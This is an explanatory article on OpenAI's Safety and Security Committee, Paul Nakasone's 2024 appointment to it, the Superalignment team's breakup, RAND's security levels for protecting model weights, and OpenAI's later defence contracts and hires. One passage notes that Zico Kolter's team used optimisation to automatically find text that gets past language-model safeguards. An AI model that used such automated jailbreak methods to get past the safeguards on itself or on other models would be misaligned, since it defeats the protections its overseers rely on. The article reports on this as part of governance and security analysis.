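# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the appointment of former NSA director Paul Nakasone

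## How the committee was formed and how Nakasone joined it

The Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. They oversee how the company tests its AI models for danger and protects them from theft. OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, days after the two leaders of the company's main long-term safety team resigned, one of whom publicly attacked the company's priorities. Sixteen days later the board gave a seat on the committee to Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general. Until that February he had led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. People still disagree about why OpenAI wanted him and what his presence means.

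### A nonprofit board over a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, an AI system as capable as a person), benefits all of humanity. Because large models cost a great deal to train, the nonprofit created a company in 2019 that could take investors' money. Under the terms described in OpenAI (2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the company, which owed its first duty to the nonprofit's charter, ahead of any return to investors. Investors could earn only a limited profit, at most 100 times their money for those in the first round. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The cap on profits lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised again, but the nonprofit kept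 control of the company.

OpenAI's small board, most of whose members had no stake in the business, had the legal power to dismiss its management. On November 17, 2023, it removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said that day that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The staff rebelled. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal and broken the news to Altman, but then wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in it. Within days Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever and several of the others who had voted him out gave up their seats. According to Analytics India Magazine, Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only director whose position did not change.

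A new board formed with Bret Taylor as chair. In March 2024, after an outside investigation, it expressed "full confidence" in Altman and returned him to his seat as a director, according to *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Nicole Seligman, formerly general counsel of Sony, joined in the same round of appointments. In November 2023, the directors had used their formal power to remove the chief executive, but the removal failed when employees would not go along. Because the committee got its authority from the board, that episode matters in judging how much authority the committee has in practice.

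### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever also led the Superalignment team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, a problem the company said it did not know how to solve. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years.

The team never received the computing power it was promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its allocation never came close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them added that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The sources were anonymous, and one disputed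 the others' view that things had got worse after Altman's return, saying the problems dated from the team's first days. But they agreed that the team did not get the promised share, and Leike wrote under his own name that it had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. On May 17 Leike posted that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. The company said the change would integrate safety work more closely with the rest of its research and had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman conceded that there was "a lot more to do". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a longer reply, signed for both himself and Altman,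 that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. In the same weeks, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known of the clause and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI dropped the policy. By the last week of May, OpenAI had broken a public promise to its safety researchers, and many of them had left.

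### The committee of May 28

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike's post and did not mention the resignations. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions", and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards. The board would then consider the results and publicly describe what it adopted, as far as safety and security allowed. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had begun training its next frontier model, the successor to the system behind ChatGPT.

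Taylor chaired the committee and led it with three other directors, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it: Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist; Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness, the team that tests models for severe risks; Lilian Weng, head of safety systems; Matt Knight, head of security; and John Schulman, a cofounder and head of alignment science, who had taken over what remained of the Superalignment team's work. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts and named two, John Carlin and Rob Joyce. Carlin was a former Justice Department official. Joyce, an NSA veteran who had been a homeland security adviser to Donald Trump, was already advising the company on security before Nakasone arrived.

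The same day, the Associated Press criticized the committee as "filled with company insiders" in a story published by PBS NewsHour, *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024). A week later, IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) made the same point and cited TechCrunch's observation that OpenAI had not disclosed how many outside experts it would consult or how much influence they would have. Insiders did hold a majority, since Altman and the five staff members made up six of the nine members. Bloomberg gave the same count in a report carried by TechCentral.

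The six members' jobs matter more than their number. The committee was to review OpenAI's safeguards, which Madry, Weng, Knight and Schulman largely ran. Altman, whose priorities as chief executive Leike had attacked, would help decide whether the criticism was fair, then vote on the committee's advice again as a member of the full board. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed Altman, had just argued in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Capelouto (2024), in *OpenAI forms safety council*, reported their argument alongside the news of the committee.

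The heads of these teams knew better than anyone where the safeguards were weak, and the review would have been hard to finish in 90 days without them, but the committee could have questioned them without giving them seats. A listed company's finance director answers to the audit committee but does not sit on it, because the committee is examining the finance director's own accounts. OpenAI accepted this principle less than four months later, when it removed every employee from the committee.

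### Nakasone's appointment

On June 13, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Nakasone had joined its board and that his "first priority" would be the Safety and Security Committee. One of the two reasons it gave was the need to protect its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model outside the company's control.

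OpenAI also hoped that Nakasone would help it understand how AI could improve security more generally, by detecting and responding to attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. Taylor praised his "unparalleled experience in areas like cybersecurity", and Nakasone said that OpenAI's mission matched his own values and his experience of public service. Journalists added a motive that the company had not stated. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024), OpenAI was looking to convince sceptics that it took safety seriously, and a *Washington Post* report in the Sun Journal placed the appointment amid OpenAI's efforts to quiet criticism of its security practices. OpenAI could have had both motives.

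Nakasone spent his career in the Army, much of it in intelligence. He was the senior intelligence officer of units from battalion to corps, and directed intelligence for the allied joint command in Kabul. He then moved into computer operations, leading the Cyber National Mission Force, a part of Cyber Command, and Joint Task Force-ARES, which fought the Islamic State online. From October 2016 he commanded the Army's own cyber branch. In 2018 Trump chose him for two posts that one officer then held together, director of the NSA and commander of Cyber Command. He started in both on May 4 of that year, and President Biden kept him on. When he handed over to General Timothy Haugh on February 2, 2024, after 37 years of service, he had led Cyber Command longer than anyone before him. NSA (2024) credited him with greatly expanding the agency's cybersecurity work, including a centre for unclassified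 cooperation with outside partners, and with announcing an Artificial Intelligence Security Center.

After leaving the NSA, Nakasone went first to Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, which named him founding director of its new Institute of National Security in May. He started there on June 1, according to Vanderbilt University's *Institute of National Security*. He also became a research professor of engineering and an adviser to the university's chancellor. He took his seat at OpenAI twelve days after starting at Vanderbilt, a little over four months after he left government.

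### The two jobs of the NSA

The disagreement about Nakasone stems from the NSA's two roles. The first is signals intelligence, or SIGINT, in which the agency collects foreign targets' communications and the emissions of their radar and weapons, then passes what it learns to US policymakers and military forces. The second is defending what the government calls national security systems, the networks that carry its military and secret business. NSA's *Mission Is Just The Beginning* lists warning of attacks, supplying protective products, and securing the cryptography of nuclear command and control as part of this work. The NSA used to call the two roles its "two national missions" on its website, and traced its responsibilities to an executive order of December 1981.

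Cyber Command also combines defense and offense. When Nakasone took over, NSA (2018) listed the command's tasks as defending the Defense Department's networks, defending the country against cyberattacks of significant consequence, and providing "cyber capabilities" to support military operations, which covers attacks on others' networks.

Breaking into foreign networks and defending one's own draw on much the same knowledge, because an agency that does the first learns how intruders get in. This makes a former NSA director attractive to OpenAI, which has most reason to fear theft by other countries' intelligence services, and Nakasone knows from the inside how such a service works. ChatGPT users may see his career quite differently. People type medical worries, legal troubles and drafts of private letters into the program, and for nearly six years Nakasone ran an organisation whose business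 was to obtain communications. He was both a defender of networks and a collector of other people's messages, and much of the argument about him mentions only one of these roles.

OpenAI's biography of Nakasone said that at the NSA he was responsible for "safeguarding the United States' digital infrastructure" and for advancing the country's cyberdefence. It did not mention the agency's interception of communications. Such an omission is ordinary in a press release and proves nothing about motive, but a reader who learned about the NSA only from OpenAI's announcement would not have understood why anyone objected.

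### Kolter's arrival and the change of September 16

The board's next appointment was Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) announced on August 8 that he would join both the board and the committee. He was the first director on the committee to specialise in AI safety research. He studies the robustness of AI models, meaning how well they withstand inputs designed to make them fail. In 2023 his team showed how to get past the safeguards of large language models automatically, using an optimisation procedure to search for text that defeats them. Kolter also advised Gray Swan, a start-up that works on AI safety and security.

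The committee was also losing expertise. On August 26, the day the 90-day review period ended, Fortune (2024) reported an exodus of safety researchers from OpenAI that included Schulman. He had been on the committee for less than three months, and OpenAI had put him in charge of the Superalignment team's work after Sutskever and Leike left.

The results appeared three weeks later, on September 16, in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The board adopted recommendations in five areas. The governance recommendation made the committee an "independent Board oversight committee" with the authority to delay a model's release. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer members.

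OpenAI listed the committee's four members without mentioning those who had left or explaining the change. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted Altman's removal as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. This seems the best explanation, since the new membership addressed almost every part of the main complaint made in May. No member now worked for the company, so nobody would be reviewing their own team. But all four were still directors of a board on which Altman sat, and the full board shared in the oversight of releases. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who had been a director when the board tried to dismiss Altman, and the other three joined after that attempt failed.

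The change gave Nakasone more influence. In June he had been one of ten members, six of whom were OpenAI employees, including the head of security. By mid-September he was one of four, and the only one who had made a career of attacking and defending computer networks. To judge for itself whether OpenAI could keep a foreign government away from its model weights, the committee would depend heavily on his expertise. Nakasone has remained a director since, and *Our structure*, OpenAI's description of the company after its 2025 reorganisation, lists him as one.

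### Three readings of the appointment

People who accept OpenAI's explanation say it needed someone who understood how hostile states break into networks, and that few people understood this better than Nakasone. Others see the appointment as a message to Washington. In their view, OpenAI wanted officials of both parties to trust it with powerful technology, so it chose a general who had served under both Trump and Biden. Critics of US surveillance, including former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, see a tie to the intelligence agencies that could give the government access to what people tell ChatGPT. Roytburg (2024) reported Snowden's warning never to trust OpenAI the day after the appointment.

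## The case that Nakasone brought real security expertise

People who accept OpenAI's explanation for the appointment start with what the company could lose if its model weights were stolen. A large model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights.

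OpenAI's critics worried most about theft by a foreign government, above all China's. Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, told VentureBeat it was plausible that "within two years, these models will have significant national security importance". But Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not do society great harm. The case for Nakasone therefore rested more on future models than on those of 2024, and on the years it can take to build defences against a state.

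### The intrusion of 2023

On July 4, 2024, three weeks after Nakasone joined the board, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The story, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relied on two people familiar with the incident. The hacker took details of OpenAI's designs from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

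OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not call the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

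OpenAI's executives may well have been right that the intruder worked alone, but this is hard to determine, and a government service that wanted OpenAI's research would have had good reason to pose as a lone hacker. They settled the question among themselves, although intelligence agencies employ people to answer it. A director who had spent years working against state hackers could have asked the executives for their evidence, and would have known whom to call for a second opinion.

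The hacker got no weights, which made the loss much smaller than it could have been, but design knowledge is also valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to the RAND study of weights, reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It warns that a rival who stole such methods could skip years of work. Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are scattered through code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee forum is an obvious place to look for them.

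### Aschenbrenner's memo and his firing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young member of the Superalignment team, tried to get OpenAI's directors to act on security. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. As he understood it, the board then "hassled leadership about security". He said human resources gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

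The Times took the incident to be the messaging intrusion, but the dates make this doubtful. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023. Aschenbrenner joined the Superalignment team when it was new, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), and OpenAI announced that team in July. He also told Patel that when he lost his job, in April 2024, his shares were about to begin vesting, which usually happens a year after joining. The memo he wrote a few weeks before the incident can therefore hardly have come before an intrusion in early 2023. A footnote to Patel's transcript withdraws an earlier link to an incident without identifying the right one. Either OpenAI had a second serious incident that year, or one of the accounts has the order wrong.

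The Information first reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said his supposed leak was a document of ideas on preparedness and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. The company had publicly given the Superalignment team four years from July 2023, so the date was hardly secret. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he did not at first remember who had received the document, and objected to his discussing policy with outsiders. He said the company told him outright that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him.

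OpenAI denies that it fired him over the memo. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in the report carried by The Star that the company appreciated the concerns he raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said the company disagreed with many of his later claims. A month earlier, OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

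Former colleagues gave Goldman a mixed picture of Aschenbrenner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time, praised his readiness to take responsibility for stalled work. A current OpenAI researcher found his bluntness with superiors alarming. Two people said they had heard him tell the head of the data company Scale AI how many chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the Scale AI head both deny it, and the alleged remark played no part in his firing. Aschenbrenner also had something to promote, because he published his long essay *Situational Awareness* the same month and launched an investment fund on the same theme.

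Both accounts may be partly true. An employer can have a real complaint about a document and still punish the employee more harshly because of an earlier quarrel. Aschenbrenner alleges little more than that. Bourgeois denied that the memo led to the firing, but her statement did not address the formal warning. Aschenbrenner is the only source for what the company told him in private.

How the directors learned about weak security matters more to the argument about Nakasone than the reason for the firing. A junior employee went over his managers' heads to tell them and, by his own account, received a warning for it. A director who understood security could have raised the subject without waiting for a memo or risking discipline from human resources.

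### What it takes to stop a state

The defences OpenAI needed depended on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six government experts, and defined five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop. SL1 can stop amateurs, and SL2 can stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals. SL3 is enough against crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, which can each run more than a hundred of these a year. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing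 so would probably take help from the national security community.

Experience like Nakasone's matters most from SL4 upwards. State hackers can draw on large stocks of software flaws unknown to their makers, and some of their methods may be years ahead of public knowledge. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights and judged eight of them likely feasible only for such states. Some senior security specialists did not know of certain state methods or thought them impossible. A company cannot plan against attacks its staff have never heard of, so RAND wants a security team at SL4 to have specific experience of state attackers, and wants people who have dealt with intelligence agencies to help test its defences.

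Lisa Thiergart estimated in a later talk, *Security*, that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. No company publishes its level, so this was an informed guess. If it was right, the labs were weakest against the attackers a former NSA director knows best.

The specialists RAND consulted agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the upper two. Some thought SL3 was enough against anybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. If the second group is right, no director could make OpenAI's weights safe from China, though a good one could still make them harder to steal.

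### What Nakasone had run

Nakasone's two posts had involved both cyber offense and defense. Vanderbilt University's *Episode 10* credits him with efforts to counter Iranian cyber threats and protect Ukraine from Russian malware.

Two centres created during Nakasone's tenure at the NSA did the work closest to OpenAI's needs, and Lennon's *OpenAI Appoints Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone to Board of Directors* lists both. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center is the agency's unclassified channel to outside partners, so it gave Nakasone practice in working with organisations that lack security clearances. The AI Security Center is closer in subject but is weaker evidence of his expertise. When he announced it in September 2023, he warned that the American lead in AI "should not be taken for granted", according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).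 He left office four months later, too soon to have built much of a record there.

One decision Nakasone made at the NSA also supports the view of him as a defender. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can save it for its own attacks or help the maker fix it. In Dartmouth's account of his remarks, Nakasone recalled that the NSA once found a flaw and "raced to get the patch up". He then asked government lawyers whether the agency could take public credit, which it had never done before, and in early 2020 he decided that it should.

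Running an intelligence agency does not prove that someone can keep secrets safe. RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, and it cites a November 2017 New York Times report on a breach and leaked secrets that had shaken the NSA. Six months later Nakasone took over the agency, whose specialist staff had just seen it lose its own material. OpenAI's directors had reason to want someone who had dealt with such a loss.

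Nakasone's knowledge also came from command. His host at *A Front Row View of the NSA*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, remarked that he had risen from one star to four in just six years. A general who leads cyber units learns what opponents want, how patient they are and which defences have held, though he does not configure servers himself.

### What he and OpenAI's leaders have said

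Nakasone's published statement on joining OpenAI was two sentences long and did not mention cybersecurity. He praised the company's mission and said he looked forward to helping make AGI safe and beneficial. Taylor, the board's chair, made the security argument in OpenAI's announcement, saying that AI could help people on a huge scale only if companies "securely built and deployed" it. The announcement included no statement from Altman.

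Nakasone's best-known remarks since then have been about the country's security. In Las Vegas in August 2024, he said that national security work employed fifteen times as many people over 50 as under 30, according to Defense One's *National-security workforce needs young people, former NSA chief says* (2024). Early the next year, he told DistrictCon, a security conference in Washington, that the United States was falling "increasingly behind" its adversaries in cyberspace, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*. On a U.S. Army War College podcast recorded in March 2025, he stressed the need for strong partnerships between government and private companies. He held similar views in office, predicting a period of "intense competition" with China a few months before he left the NSA, according to the agency's *GEN Nakasone Offers Insight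 into Future of Cybersecurity and SIGINT* (2023).

In 2025 Nakasone interviewed Altman, who appeared by video, at a Vanderbilt conference on modern conflict. According to Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman on future AI* (2025), Altman called national security one of the areas that AI would affect most, and said he wanted the United States and "the democratic world" to build the technology's future. Those are reasons for OpenAI to want a general's advice, but they concern the security of countries. Vanderbilt's account contains no exchange about how OpenAI protects its models. That omission is weak evidence about Nakasone's work on the committee, because directors seldom discuss their companies' defences in public, and a good one would have particular reason not to.

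### What a director can change

As a director, Nakasone can press for money, influence senior appointments, ask for outside tests and refuse to accept vague answers, though he cannot write OpenAI's access controls or search its logs for intruders. Many of the measures on the RAND list depend on decisions that a head of security can request but only the people at the top can make. At SL3, a company should hire an elite outside team to attack its systems, with substantial funding and access to the code. At SL4, the security team must have the power to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want, leak prevention must come ahead of other goals, and the company must vet its investors.

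Aschenbrenner's main complaint, as he told Patel, was that his managers called security their top priority but put other things first when it required serious money or a trade-off. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, however, said in the report carried by The Star that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. A director who can see the budget and knows what protection against a state costs is better placed than either man to tell whether the company is spending enough.

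The hardest choices concern people. Federal and California law prevent OpenAI from barring employees because of their nationality, and Knight said the company needed "the best and brightest minds", with some risk attached. So it has to limit what each person can access. Some of the specialists in the RAND study thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. To protect methods as well as weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, so that each employee knows only part of the whole. Their top two levels include government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Nakasone worked under rules like these for decades and knows which of them stop spies and which only inconvenience staff. He may also underrate how much they hinder a research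 company, whose staff make progress partly by talking freely to each other.

Nakasone's contacts are a smaller advantage than they appear. A former NSA director knows which officials would see signs of an attack on OpenAI, and they are likely to take his call. But he is not allowed to pass on secrets he learned in office, and the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center exists so that outside partners can work with the agency without a personal introduction.

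### Whether OpenAI needed to give him a vote

OpenAI could have bought much of this knowledge without adding a director. It already had advice from Rob Joyce, another NSA veteran, and it employed Knight. The experience with state attackers that RAND calls for belongs in the security team, which works on the defences every day. Nakasone was also starting a university institute the same month. For the money and attention that a board seat takes, OpenAI might have hired several people who had recently defended networks against Chinese or Russian hackers and could work for it full time.

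The objection is right about the engineering, and OpenAI still had to hire such people after the appointment. It is weaker on oversight. Managers can ignore an adviser, whereas a director has a vote and can take a dispute to the full board. The board also needs someone who understands the head of security's answers. The four directors on the original committee were two technology executives, a lawyer and Altman, and none of them had made a career of defending networks. Without Nakasone, they would have had to take the company's assurances about foreign spies largely on trust or rely on advisers the company had chosen.

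The effect of a director like Nakasone on the risk of a breach is difficult to measure. Companies that expect attacks have more reason to appoint security specialists, so a simple comparison of companies with and without them could make the specialists look useless or even harmful. A board that asks better questions may also uncover intrusions that another board would have missed, which would make the company's record look worse. Outsiders also cannot easily count OpenAI's breaches. They learned of the 2023 intrusion from a newspaper, fifteen months after the company told its staff.

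## The case that the appointment was a message to Washington

Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's defences in June 2024, but they could see who had joined its board. If OpenAI chose Nakasone partly because outsiders would see the appointment, economists would call it a signal, meaning a visible choice intended to convey something the audience cannot check for itself. In Michael Spence's standard example from 1973, a degree can help a job applicant who learned nothing useful at university, as long as able people find degrees easier to earn than others do. A signal is informative only if it is harder to send for those who lack the quality. Any company can announce that it takes security seriously, so outsiders learn little from the announcement alone.

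A board seat costs a company little money, so Nakasone risked more on this signal than OpenAI did. His reputation would suffer if a foreign government stole OpenAI's weights while he was a director. He also did not need the post. Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that he was a "huge get", given how many options he had after leaving government. A careless company would have found him harder to recruit. But he could judge OpenAI's defences properly only after joining, so his acceptance was better evidence of what he expected than of how good the defences were.

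### Who the message could have been for

Defence and intelligence agencies had the most money to spend. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door*, published by an institute that argues for military restraint, cited a finding that US military and intelligence contracts with major technology firms from 2019 to 2022 had a combined ceiling of at least $53 billion. It concluded that OpenAI "apparently wants in on the cash". These agencies also handle secrets, and a director who had spent years in defence and intelligence could make an unfamiliar supplier look less risky to them.

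Lawmakers, by contrast, could offer OpenAI patience as they decided how strictly to regulate AI. Some had begun asking about the resignations and the 2023 intrusion. In July 2024 a group of senators including Warner wrote to Altman (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*), asking whether the company would involve independent experts in its governance, for example on the Safety and Security Committee, and whether it would let government agencies test its next model before release.

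In OpenAI's reply, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon cited the committee's creation and its review of OpenAI's processes, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* mentioned Nakasone's seat on the committee when it reported the reply. Altman added publicly that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to the next model. So within two months of the appointment, OpenAI was using the committee to reassure Washington. The senators' letter also shows the limits of that reassurance, since Warner had praised the appointment warmly in June and still wanted answers in July.

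The appointment was poorly suited to reassuring OpenAI's safety critics, because a specialist in network defence had no obvious remedy for Leike's complaints. It would have been better suited to reassuring business customers. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the data they entrust to the company, and an American bank might well feel safer with a former NSA director on the board, though a European bank might feel less safe.

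Nakasone's reputation was most valuable among officials and members of Congress who already knew him, and he had not cut himself off from them. In September 2024 he dismissed the idea that he was now an outsider, according to The Record's *Nakasone on his new gig at Vanderbilt*.

### From a ban on military use to the Army secretary

OpenAI began to move towards defence work while Nakasone was still at the NSA. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then dropped the general ban on military use but kept a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. In The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted to pursue some national security uses that matched its mission. He gave the example of cybersecurity tools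 with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and said one goal of the change was "the ability to have these discussions".

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as its software did not directly involve weapons. She called the distinction disingenuous because weapons depend on the command systems around them. Her reading turned out to be fairly accurate, though DARPA's cybersecurity work does not seem to have been a pretext.

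Nakasone joined the board five months later. During 2024 OpenAI also built a national security staff, with Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, leading partnerships and Sasha Baker, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy, leading policy. In October, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described the company's sales effort. A week later, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) published its own approach to the subject. By the end of the year it had partnered with Anduril, a defence company, to use OpenAI's models against drones.

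When Nakasone interviewed Altman at the Vanderbilt summit on April 10, 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would "really want to engage in national security areas", according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025). He did not expect to help the Pentagon develop a weapons platform in the foreseeable future, but he would not rule it out. "I will never say never, because the world could get really weird," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Altman Won’t Rule Out Helping Pentagon on AI Weapons* (2025).

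This was the most public use of the appointment before a military audience. It was also an ordinary event for both men, because Nakasone's institute hosted the summit, which was in its fourth year and had other keynote speakers.

### What the 2025 contract was worth

The Defense Department gave OpenAI its first publicly listed contract on June 16, 2025. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million agreement for prototypes to address national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central AI office. OpenAI (2025) described the work in gentler terms, citing better health care for service members, easier analysis of purchasing data, and cyber defence. At the same time, it launched OpenAI for Government, which gathered its existing public-sector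 work under one name.

OpenAI called the $200 million a ceiling, and the department committed only $1,999,998 at the start. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) described the deal as more solid than most large Pentagon technology contracts because it was due to finish in about a year, while others spread their headline sums over as much as a decade. Later records in HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, suggest otherwise. By the end of March 2026, the department had moved the end date to June 2027 and raised its commitment by one dollar.

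That figure may be incomplete. The agreement is an "other transaction agreement", which the Pentagon can use for prototypes without the standard federal contract terms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, said in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the department needs better data on such deals. Even so, the $2 million on record is a hundredth of the $200 million in the headlines. Breaking Defense calculated that even the full $200 million ceiling equalled only 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed.

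Cyber Command, which Nakasone used to lead, also became an OpenAI customer. In October 2025 it signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training", with the full amount committed upfront, according to a second HigherGov record. That was more than the Pentagon's AI office had committed to its much better-known contract. The database lists both agreements as competitively awarded, and neither record connects them to Nakasone.

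### The hires of 2026

OpenAI's next prominent recruits had recently left the Trump administration. The company hired them in the same year that it reached a disputed agreement with the Pentagon over surveillance and other uses of its models. In June 2026 it hired Dean Ball, a former senior adviser in the White House science office and a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. He was to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which would study the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, wrote that it was recruiting as hard for expertise in regulation as for research talent.

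On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Secretary of the Army two months earlier, would become its senior counselor for national security modernization. He would advise outside partners, especially US allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need. Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of ordering custom-built systems, a change that would help companies like OpenAI.

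Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University's business school, warned that former Army Secretary Driscoll's role at OpenAI could raise conflict-of-interest concerns, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). The general worry is that officials who expect such jobs may favour a future employer while in office, or bring it inside knowledge afterwards. This worry applies even if Driscoll did OpenAI no favours. Lee also called the hire part of a "trend" of recruiting significant officials to strengthen the company's relations and business with government, and Rogelberg lists Nakasone as an earlier case.

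### What can be inferred from the sequence

Lee's description of the trend is fair, but it does not establish why OpenAI wanted Nakasone in June 2024. A company can appoint a director for his knowledge, find that officials have become more responsive, and then hire more people like him. The market also changed. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Pentagon's AI office was soon looking for several AI suppliers at once. The day after OpenAI's contract became public, an official from that office told Breaking Defense that partnerships with other leading AI companies would follow within weeks.

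In July 2025 the Defense Department office that had given OpenAI its contract gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling. None of the three had a former NSA director on its board, which is the best evidence against the idea that Nakasone won OpenAI the contract. OpenAI may still have hoped in 2024 that he would help it win such contracts.

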